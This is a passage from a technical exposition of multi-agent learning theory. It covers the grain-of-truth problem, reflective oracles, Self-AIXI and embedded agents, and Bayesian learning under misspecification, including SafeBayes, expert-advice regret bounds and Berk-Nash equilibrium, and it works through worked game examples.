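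A program can also approximate the mixture itself from below, so the mixture belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI's choices can't be approximated this way, because choosing an action means comparing two values, and rising estimates don't settle which is larger. Suppose a long calculation has shown that lever A is worth at least 0.6 and lever B at least 0.5. A program in the mixture that has produced nothing so far may still produce an output that raises the bound on B to 0.7, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's class. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the theorem that a Bayesian agent's forecasts merge with the truth then no longer applies.

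Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't solve the problem. Once Ann's class includes Ben's policy, her beliefs change, and so may her best policy. Ben's class may not contain her new policy, and adding it may change his policy in turn. Giving the agents more computing power doesn't help either. An agent that could tell which programs eventually stop could work out a policy almost as good as AIXI's, though not AIXI's exact choices. But even if its class contained every environment it could compute with this extra power, a world with a second agent like it would still be outside the class.

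### Finding a class that contains its own best responses

The full grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains best responses to beliefs over the class itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) formalize this as two requirements in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The true distribution over histories must be absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's beliefs, whichever policies from the class the other agents use. The class must also contain at least one best response to those beliefs.

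A tiny class can easily meet these requirements. If the class contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium, each player is certain of the other's strategy and has nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large because it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many strategies.

The end-date strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperate until a fixed round or until someone defects, are one of the few small classes that work. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that the class no longer works if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs and discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier example, suppose Ann is 90% sure that Ben always defects and gives 10% to tit-for-tat. Defecting in round 1 gives her an expected total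 of 11.93, against 11.10 for cooperating. If Ben cooperated in round 1, she then knows that he plays tit-for-tat, so her best plan is to cooperate from round 2 on, and both players cooperate from round 3. Her best response is therefore to defect in round 1 and cooperate afterwards if Ben cooperated in that round. This is neither tit-for-tat nor an end-date strategy, so none of Ben's hypotheses match it.

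### Questions to a reflective oracle

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might not be able to compute. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program T may flip coins, and it may also consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if its answers obey two rules:

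- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In every other case the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random. This happens when a program outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and the remaining cases all involve programs that sometimes run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

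Wyeth and colleagues follow Fallenstein's stricter version, in which the oracle has to pick a single cutoff q for each program and input. For T, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, and may randomize only at the cutoff. In effect, it treats T as a program that always stops and outputs 1 with probability q. An agent can repeatedly halve the range containing q, so ten queries narrow it to an interval of width 1/1024.

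The oracle can handle a program designed to contradict it because it can randomize its answers. Let T be a program that contains its own source code, asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then a would be 1, and T would never output 1.
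- If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then a would be 0, and T would always output 1.
- The only value left is 1 − a = 1/2. The oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, and T outputs each bit half the time.

If T used a threshold of 0.3 instead, by the same reasoning it would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.7. The contrary environment described earlier defeats any computable forecaster by calculating the forecast exactly and inverting it. A program that consults a reflective oracle gets only a random answer at the point where inverting a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

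### Why a reflective oracle exists

It isn't obvious that one device can answer all such queries consistently, because changing one answer changes the behavior of every program that relies on it. The original proof uses a fixed-point argument. A candidate oracle is any list that gives, for each query, the probability of answering 1. Running every program with a candidate determines which answers the two rules permit, and the candidate is reflective if its own answers are among them.

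For the contrary program, if a candidate has a > 1/2, T outputs mostly 0, so the rules require a = 0. If it has a < 1/2, T outputs mostly 1, so the rules require a = 1. At a = 1/2 the rules permit every answer, including 1/2. Without randomization, a could only be 0 or 1, and neither is consistent. The same idea explains why every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano applied it to all the queries at once.

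Their proof doesn't show how to construct the oracle. Leike and colleagues give a search that builds one in levels. At level k, the search has a table of answers to the first k queries on a fixed list, each answer probability rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. To check a table, it runs each program in those queries for at most k steps and looks for violations of the two rules. If the table passes, the search extends it to level k + 1. If no extension passes, the search backtracks and tries a different table at an earlier level.

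Each level has finitely many tables, so the search can return to any level only finitely often. Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one endless path runs through the levels, and the search eventually settles on one. The oracle this path defines is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to it, although nobody can tell when a guess is close.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and reliably do the opposite. Leike and colleagues also prove that a reflective oracle can't be used to determine in general which programs halt. The oracle's random answers leave out the information needed to do so.

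### How an agent finds its best response

Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate. The oracle fills in the missing probability wherever such a program might run forever. The class includes all ordinary computable environments. It also includes the Bayesian mixture over the class, because a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts.

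The best response has to be in the class too. Ordinary computation runs into trouble when two actions are worth exactly the same, because a program that calculates both values ever more precisely never finds out which is larger. Leike and colleagues instead use a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2,

where V(A) and V(B) are the expected values of actions A and B, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes action A if the answer is 1. With values of 0.62 and 0.60, the probability is 0.51, so the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

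These random answers also produce equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben play one round of matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each knows the other's program, and both programs choose in this way. Ann shows heads with probability a and Ben with probability b. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails 1 − b, so her program's probability is b, and she shows heads if the oracle answers that b is above 1/2. Ben's program's probability is 1 − a.

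If b were above 1/2, Ann would always show heads, so Ben would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, Ann would always show tails, so Ben would always show heads and b would be 1. Only a = b = 1/2 is consistent. At these probabilities, each player does equally well with heads or tails, but the oracle must still break both ties with probability 1/2, because any other probability would make one of its answers wrong.

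Leike and colleagues prove the general version for any number of agents in any computable multi-agent environment. If the agents know the environment and one another's policies, they can all play best responses to one another, even after histories that never occur.

### Agents that do not know the game

The problem is harder when the agents have to learn what game they are in. As the two-lever example showed, a Bayesian agent can fail to learn to act well even when the class contains the truth. Leike and colleagues use Leike and Hutter's earlier work on badly chosen priors to show that the same failure can happen between two agents.

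In their example, Ann and Ben play matching pennies without knowing it, with the same payoffs of 1 and 0. Ann repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and Ben always shows heads, so she wins two rounds in three and he wins one in three. Each starts out nearly certain that deviating from this behavior will permanently end all rewards. If Ben puts the chance at 90%, he expects at most 0.1 per round from deviating, less than the 1/3 he already earns. Ann reasons the same way about her 2/3. Neither ever deviates, so neither gets evidence against the false belief, even though both priors give the truth positive weight. Ann could win every round by always showing heads, and Ben could win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. Leike and colleagues conclude that Bayesian agents are not generally guaranteed to converge in unknown games without further assumptions about their priors.

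Their positive result is for agents that use posterior sampling instead. Such an agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for enough rounds to cover most of the discounted future, then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 99% of the discounted future takes 44 rounds. In the pennies example, Ben would eventually draw an environment in which departing is safe, depart, and discover that it is safe.

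The proof has three main steps:

1. From each agent's point of view, the game and the other agents together make up a single environment. All of them run on programs with the same oracle, so this environment is in the class.
2. The class is countable and contains the truth, so the earlier result about posterior sampling applies to each agent.
3. A program with the oracle can carry out posterior sampling, so agents that use it can be part of one another's environments.

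For any epsilon above zero, the probability that every agent is within epsilon of a best response therefore tends to 1. So the agents approach an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, although they may know nothing about the game at the start, not even that other agents exist.

This is a weaker kind of equilibrium than the one for agents that know the game, since learning agents needn't know what would happen after histories they never see. The guarantee also has the same weakness as in the single-agent case, where an agent counts as optimal even after it takes an action that permanently ends all its rewards.

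Wyeth and colleagues point out that the prior's weights must add up to 1, and that a program with the oracle must be able to calculate them to any desired precision. Simplicity weights of the form 2^−K add up to less than 1, so a random draw from them would sometimes fail to produce an environment.

### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

The 2016 result left open Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the game and learn only about one another. Leike and colleagues claimed that the oracle class settled this case. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 work had neither stated that solution fully correctly nor proved it, and they supplied a proof.

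Each player needs a belief about the opponent that gives enough probability to every strategy in the class and is itself a strategy in the class. The obvious choice is a mixture with simplicity weights. Its forecast for the next move is its probability for the history including that move, divided by its probability for the history so far. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but not necessarily their ratio, because a rising numerator raises the ratio while a rising denominator lowers it.

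Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with a program that can read its own source code. The program uses as its denominator the probability that the oracle assigns to the program itself on the history so far, which it can find to any precision by repeated halving. The definition isn't circular because each forecast relies only on forecasts for shorter histories. The resulting strategy dominates every strategy in the class, in the same sense that a mixture dominates its hypotheses.

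Players who start with this belief and play best responses from the class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's assumptions. Their play therefore comes close to that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in any repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, two very impatient players both eventually show heads about half the time, unpredictably.

This is surprising because Nachbar's result applies to matching pennies, but the oracle class fails his condition that every randomizing strategy have a simpler, non-randomizing counterpart in the set. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can use the oracle in round t to find which action program t is more likely to take, and then take the opposite one. Any strategy in the class that doesn't randomize is on the list, perhaps as program 500. In round 500, the contrary strategy is certain to act differently from program 500, so program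 500 can't be its counterpart.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because they draw payoffs from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues assume that a program can compute the payoffs. Players here can be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, which almost never happens in Foster and Young's game. This is possible because the oracle can assign the missing probability of programs that never stop in different ways, which slightly changes the players' forecasts.

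Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles to programs that output more than a single bit. For a program that chooses among three actions, the oracle fixes three probabilities that add up to 1. They sort outputs into types, so that agents with different sets of actions and observations can use the same oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by considering every sequence of actions and observations that might follow its next move. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an alternative that requires less computation. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture over policies that it might be following, uses this mixture to predict its later actions, and maximizes expected reward only over its next action.

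Catt and colleagues proved their convergence results for Self-AIXI by assuming that its own policy was among the policies it considered, but they did not construct a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective-oracle class satisfies this assumption, and Meulemans and colleagues independently reach a similar result.

But an agent can have its own policy in its class and still act badly. Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Lever B gives nothing at first, but pulling it twice in a row unlocks a reward of 1 in every later step. If the agent predicts that it would go back to A after pulling B once, it expects to lose reward by pulling B. So it never pulls B, and never tests that prediction. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but not one where B needed three pulls. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind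 of failure can happen for any fixed planning depth if the simplicity prior is based on an unfavorable choice of programming language. In their theory, the failure disappears if the agent plans further and further ahead over time.

### Reasoning about similar agents

Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues go further by describing agents whose hypotheses are universes, which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations. Since each hypothesis covers both the agent's policy and its environment, learning about one can change the agent's beliefs about the other.

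Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles so that such agents can include themselves in their own hypotheses. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that mixes all the programs in a class, weighted by simplicity. The programs may consult the predictor through an oracle, which answers only whether the predictor's own probability for the next bit is above a given threshold, whereas a reflective oracle answers queries about any individual program. They prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists.

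| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | any program that uses the oracle | the shared predictor's next forecast |
| Programs that never stop | the oracle decides what they count as predicting | they add nothing to the forecast |
| Agents' priors | may differ | must be the same |
| Queries for each output | no limit | a limit that the program sets beforehand |
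| Planning | the whole discounted future | a limited number of steps, which may grow |

The new predictor handles programs that never stop in a way that is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, in which a hypothesis that predicts nothing gets no credit. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this makes little difference to long-run accuracy in a computable world, because the bound on total prediction loss holds either way.

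These agents can behave differently from AIXI because of how they evaluate actions. Suppose an agent and its opponent play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that they run the same program and will make the same choice. Otherwise the opponent is unrelated and cooperates with probability 1/2. Before deciding, the agent considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

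| Agent's action | Chance that the opponent cooperates, given this action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Defect | 0.25 | 2.00 |

An agent that uses evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about the opponent, and so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it does so if it gives the same-program hypothesis more than 3/7 of the probability. An agent that uses causal decision theory counts only what its action brings about. It would use the same 50% chance that the opponent cooperates for both actions, expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defect. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential approach because it opens up new routes to cooperation and suits today's AI prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

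A simplicity prior favors hypotheses in which agents resemble each other. Describing two unrelated 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one and stating that there are two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every choice of programming language, the simplicity prior links policies to environments, and that some pairs are linked arbitrarily strongly. They prove only that such pairs exist, using a specially built family of them. How much weight an agent would give to being similar to a particular opponent still depends on the language and on what the agent has observed.

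These agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. Two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma once may cooperate, which no Nash equilibrium of that game allows. In a long repeated game, cooperation would be much weaker evidence for the theory, since mutual cooperation can also be a Nash equilibrium.

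### Who shares the oracle, and how fast the agents learn

The convergence results for agents that model one another depend on all of them using the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Ben play one round of a game in which each gets 1 if they show the same face of a coin and 0 otherwise. It is consistent for both to show heads, and also for both to show tails, so one reflective oracle may settle on heads and another on tails. If Ann consults the first and Ben the second, she is certain that both will show heads, he is certain that both will show tails, and both get 0.

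Assuming a single shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that the theory was supposed to explain. Nachbar objected similarly to theories that require players to agree beforehand on which strategies are possible. The disagreement can also be much worse than in the example. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. If Ben can use any reflective oracle, he could follow a strategy outside Ann's class.

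Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop a rival approach called infra-Bayesianism, has also criticized the requirement that all agents share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself and a computable environment avoids most of the problem, because no other agent needs to use its oracle.

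The choice of prior also affects how fast agents learn. If Ben uses posterior sampling but initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to departing being safe, he will need a million draws on average before he tries it, or 44 million rounds at 44 rounds per draw. A more pessimistic prior would take longer still, so the theorem gives no rate of convergence to equilibrium, and nobody can give a general one without restricting the prior.

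The bound on forecasting errors does better. If Ann uses simplicity weights and a 5,000-bit program describes her whole environment, including Ben, her total expected prediction loss relative to the truth is at most about 3,466, however long they play. But like the earlier bounds, this one doesn't give a time by which she must have learned.

### What a finite machine could compute

Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical, but argue that computers can approximate them as closely as one likes. This is weaker than the sense in which computers can approximate π, where a program can be set to produce ten correct digits and we know when it has finished. The search for a reflective oracle can be stopped at any time and will give an answer, but nobody knows how good that answer is.

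Suppose the third query on the list is about a program that runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. The correct answer at a threshold of 1/2 is 1, but an answer of 0 would pass every check until the search reached level one million, because until then the program would have produced nothing. If the program never stopped, 0 would pass every check at every level. Someone watching the search couldn't tell these two cases apart before level one million. There are also many tables to search. At level 10, the table covers only ten queries, but there are about 10^30 possible tables.

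Each move depends on the finished oracle. A machine that had to move sooner would have to use whatever table it had reached, and the convergence theorems don't cover such a machine. Two machines that ran the same search and stopped at the same level would have identical tables, so shared code is one way for real programs to share an approximate oracle. If one machine searched longer, their tables might conflict.

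The approach is practical when restricted to a few short programs that always stop, because an ordinary computer can then search for oracle answers consistent with all of them. Ann and Ben's single round of matching pennies requires settling only two queries. Restricting the oracle in this way amounts to calculating an equilibrium in advance and giving both players access to it.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest a different practical counterpart, a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another, which makes forecasts without simulating an endless chain of predictions about predictions. Nothing in the theory implies that its forecasts will be consistent with how agents act on them, but an experimenter could check this in 1,000 rounds of matching pennies. Both players would get their forecasts from the same network and show the face more likely to win given the forecast,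 using a random choice from the network when both faces are equally likely to win. If the network forecast a 60% chance that Ben would show heads, Ann would show heads for certain, and a forecast that didn't anticipate this would quickly turn out wrong. Fictitious play also produces a share of heads near one half, so the experimenter would also have to check that a second program, trained on the first 500 rounds, guesses the remaining moves no better than chance.

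## A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all wrong

Reflective oracles give agents a hypothesis class that contains the truth, but no ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. A running program has only the hypotheses that fit in its memory, and often all of them are false, which makes the learner misspecified. Bayes' rule still gives it a posterior, which may settle on the least bad hypothesis or may never settle. Whether the learner acts well depends on which errors affect its decisions.

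### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose a learner watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 and that it lands heads with probability 0.6. Each starts with weight 1/2. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior odds are therefore 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails.

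After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of heads minus tails is 100. If there are 100 more heads than tails, the coin has landed heads 50.5% of the time, but the odds in favor of 0.6 over 0.4 are 1.5^100 to 1, which is more than 10^17 to 1. The learner is then practically certain that the coin is heavily biased toward heads. With 100 more tails than heads, it would be just as certain of the opposite bias. In about 91% of runs, the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses after 10,000 tosses.

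Later tosses can reverse the learner's opinion, but the posterior almost surely never converges, as an appendix to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) shows for a general version of this example. The weight of each hypothesis keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. The typical gap between the numbers of heads and tails also grows with the number of tosses, so after a million tosses the typical odds are about 10^176 to 1.

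This happens because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another and doesn't check whether any of them fits the data. If the coin landed heads with probability 0.6, 10,000 tosses would give about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The learner has seen 5,050, which is 19 standard deviations too few, so a simple check would expose the mistake.

The mistake can be expensive. Suppose that before every toss the learner may bet on either face, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1.1 if it is wrong. When it is nearly certain of 0.6 or 0.4, it expects to gain 0.16 per toss, but it actually loses 0.05 on average. It declines the bet only when the numbers of heads and tails so far differ by at most one, so it loses about 490 over 10,000 tosses.

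### The nearest hypothesis

If the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.7 instead, the posterior settles on 0.4. A head favors 0.7 by a factor of 1.75, and a tail favors 0.4 by a factor of 2. A fair coin produces heads and tails equally often on average, and each pair of one head and one tail favors 0.4 by a factor of about 1.14. After 1,000 tosses the typical odds are about 10^29 to 1 in favor of 0.4, and chance fluctuations are very unlikely to reverse them.

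The general rule measures distance from the truth by relative entropy, which also appeared in the bound on forecasting errors. When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the law of large numbers implies that the log odds of a nearer hypothesis against a farther one grow roughly as the number of observations times the difference between their relative entropies from the truth. The odds therefore eventually favor the nearest hypothesis over any farther one.

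Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for much larger classes that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Berk showed with an example that if several hypotheses are equally near, the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. The first learner is in this situation, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from a fair coin.

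| True probability of heads | Hypotheses | Relative entropy per toss | Long-run posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.0204 and 0.0204 | swings between the two |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.0204 and 0.0872 | settles on 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.0457 and 0.0498 | settles on 0.4 |

### When the nearest hypothesis is good enough

The last row of the table shows that the nearest hypothesis can be the wrong one to act on. The coin lands heads 55% of the time, but 0.4 is slightly nearer to the truth than 0.7. After a million tosses the learner is almost certain to have settled on 0.4. If it bets on the likelier face at even odds, it bets on tails and loses an average of 0.1 per toss. A learner that believed 0.7 would bet on heads and win an average of 0.1 per toss.

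The nearest hypothesis is good enough when its errors don't affect the choice. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of a worker who faces a progressive tax, so the marginal rate (the rate on the last dollar earned) is higher than the average rate. The worker believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. If the worker's hypotheses let the tax be any straight-line function of income, the best-fitting line has the right slope near the worker's actual income, so the worker chooses the right amount of work despite being wrong about the tax on other incomes. If the hypotheses allow only a tax proportional to income, the worker mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate and works too much.

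Suppose, for example, that the tax on an income z is z²/400 and that the effort of earning it costs the worker z²/200. The best income is 66.7, which leaves 33.3 after tax and effort. A worker who believes the tax is proportional ends up earning 80 and is left with 32.

Something similar holds for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the linear hypothesis nearest in relative entropy also has the smallest average squared error and gives a correct estimate of that error. So anyone who cares about squared error should be satisfied with the nearest hypothesis, if the learner finds it.

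### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen ran experiments in which the learner doesn't find the best of its hypotheses, at least for a long time. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 inputs. Under each hypothesis, Y is a weighted sum of the first p inputs plus random noise with the same variance for every data point. The learner has a prior over p, the weights and the variance. Y is actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise.

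When the noise had the same variance everywhere, 1/40, the learner's hypotheses included the truth. To make every hypothesis false, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they set all the inputs and Y to exactly zero. On tails, they generated the point as before but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the class still contained a hypothesis with the right inputs, weights and average variance. The points at zero lie exactly where this hypothesis predicts, so they ought to be harmless.

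When a true hypothesis was available, Bayes' rule gave excellent predictions and found the right number of inputs. With the easy points, the posterior moved toward hypotheses with too many inputs. The learner then predicted badly and expected smaller errors than it made. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed more data when the class allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. The results suggest, but don't prove, that a learner with no limit on the number of inputs would never recover.

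A single linear hypothesis has to use one noise variance for all points. The predictions of many complicated hypotheses nearly agree at the easy points, where every input is zero, and differ elsewhere, so their mixture's forecast is narrow at the easy points and wide at the noisy ones. This fits the data better than any single hypothesis can. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by how well the mixture of hypotheses with p inputs forecasts, so it favors large values of p. The mixture has lower log loss than even the nearest hypothesis, but its squared error is poor.

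They fix this by updating more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior always equals the prior. Their method, SafeBayes, tries 25 values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss on the next point for a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then keeps the value with the lowest total. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage that the mixture gets from averaging over them. Choosing η by the mixture's own log loss, as a Bayesian might, gives a value close to 1 and doesn't help.

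SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the class contained the truth and far better when it didn't. With the easy points, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, as expected, since half of the points carry almost no information. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and say that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data. They published a shorter account of the work in 2017.

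### Competing with the best expert

A low learning rate also allows a guarantee that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. In prediction with expert advice, a learner has N experts, which could be programs, people or hypotheses, and gives them equal weights at the start. In each of T rounds, it picks an expert at random in proportion to its weight and follows it. Each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round, and the learner then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, this update is exactly Bayes' rule.

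Let L be the total loss of the best expert in hindsight, and let the weights start with a total of 1.

1. At the end, the total weight is at least the best expert's weight, which is e^(−ηL)/N.
2. Each round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's expected loss in that round.
3. Putting these together, the learner's total expected loss is at most L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

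The best choice of η makes the last two terms equal, and the learner's regret is at most √((T/2) ln N). For two experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59, or 0.6% of the largest possible loss. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method but not its random draws.

Suppose one expert always guesses heads and another always guesses tails, and a learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of whichever expert did better. Over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, and the better expert makes about 4,960. The average regret is therefore about 40 whatever the learner does, so no learner can guarantee a lower regret.

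The same learning rate would have kept the learner with the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 from becoming extremely certain. With 100 more heads than tails, its odds in favor of 0.6 would be about 2.6 to 1 instead of 10^17 to 1, and it would forecast heads with probability 0.54.

### Too many hypotheses to combine

The expert bound grows with the number of experts and becomes infinite when there are uncountably many. The bound on a Bayesian mixture's log loss depends on each hypothesis's weight, so it is also no help when the weights have to be zero. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) gives an example of the uncountable classes mentioned earlier, on which every mixture does badly. Each mixture's regret grows linearly with time, while another predictor's regret is sublinear, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

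The data in his example are an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which one third of the symbols are 1s in the long run. The class contains one expert for each such sequence. The expert forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 as long as the data match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it forecasts a 2 with certainty forever, although 2 never occurs. On any such sequence, the matching expert has an average log loss of about 0.64 per symbol. A predictor that always forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3, whatever the sequence, does just as well.

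A Bayesian mixture does much worse, even with the best prior, which weights sequences as if a coin with bias 1/3 had generated them. When the last symbol was a 1, two thirds of the mixture's weight belonged to experts whose sequence had a 0 there, and all of these experts now forecast a 2. The mixture therefore gives probability 2/3 to a 2, which never occurs. After a 0, it gives a 2 probability 1/3. Over 1,000 symbols the mixture's log loss is about 1,273, compared with 637 for the simple predictor and 1,099 for guessing all three symbols with equal probability.

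The theorem doesn't apply directly to programs, because any program's class is countable. But a program with one expert for every typical sequence of 1,000 symbols would have the same problem for its first 1,000 symbols, because each expert's weight would be about e^(−637).

A learner can sometimes predict well even if its hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) notes that a mixture over all coins with rational biases learns to forecast every coin, including those with irrational biases. In general, though, nobody has a test for whether a mixture over a given class will predict well. Ryabko therefore advises choosing a class that includes the truth. A learner can do this by treating whatever it can't model as completely arbitrary. For example, a weather model might predict what happens after rain and allow anything at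 other times. Infra-Bayesianism builds a similar idea into its hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

### When the environment reacts

The expert bound compares the learner with experts who faced the same sequence of losses. If the environment reacts to the learner, following another expert would have led to different losses, so the bound doesn't show how well the learner would have done by following that expert.

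Suppose the learner plays 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, against an opponent who cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. The learner has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. It starts by choosing between them at random, so it soon defects, and from then on the opponent defects too. Defecting is the better reply to defection, so the learner gradually shifts its weight to the expert that always defects and ends up with about 10,000 points.

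The guarantee still holds. Payoffs here range from 0 to 5, so the bound is about 294, and the learner has done nearly as well as the better expert would have done against the opponent's actual moves. But if the learner had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 30,000. The regret bound doesn't include this loss of about 20,000, because regret is calculated from the opponent's actual moves, not the moves it would have made if the learner had cooperated. To include the loss, a learner would need a model of how the opponent responds, and that model could be wrong.

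### Beliefs and actions that sustain each other

An agent's actions determine what data it sees, so they also determine which of its wrong hypotheses fits best. Esponda and Pouzo study the points at which beliefs and actions stop changing. In their Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the player's beliefs. Those beliefs put weight only on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy weighted by how often the player takes each action. If the players' hypotheses include the truth and only one hypothesis fits the data best, this is a Nash equilibrium. The definition doesn't limit how wrong a player can be about actions it never takes.

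In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus the effect of the praise or criticism, plus noise. Students who do badly usually do better the next time, and students who do well usually do worse. The instructor criticizes bad performances and praises good ones, and so concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

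Suppose dishonesty also lowers the instructor's utility by twice the distance of the performance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes the 81% of students who perform less than 0.88 above average, while an instructor without the false belief would criticize only half. Criticized students improve by 0.33 on average and praised students get worse by 1.43, so the instructor keeps seeing data that fit the belief. This harshness also raises the apparent advantage of criticism over praise to 1.76, compared with 1.60 if the instructor criticized only below-average students.

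In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller has ruled out.

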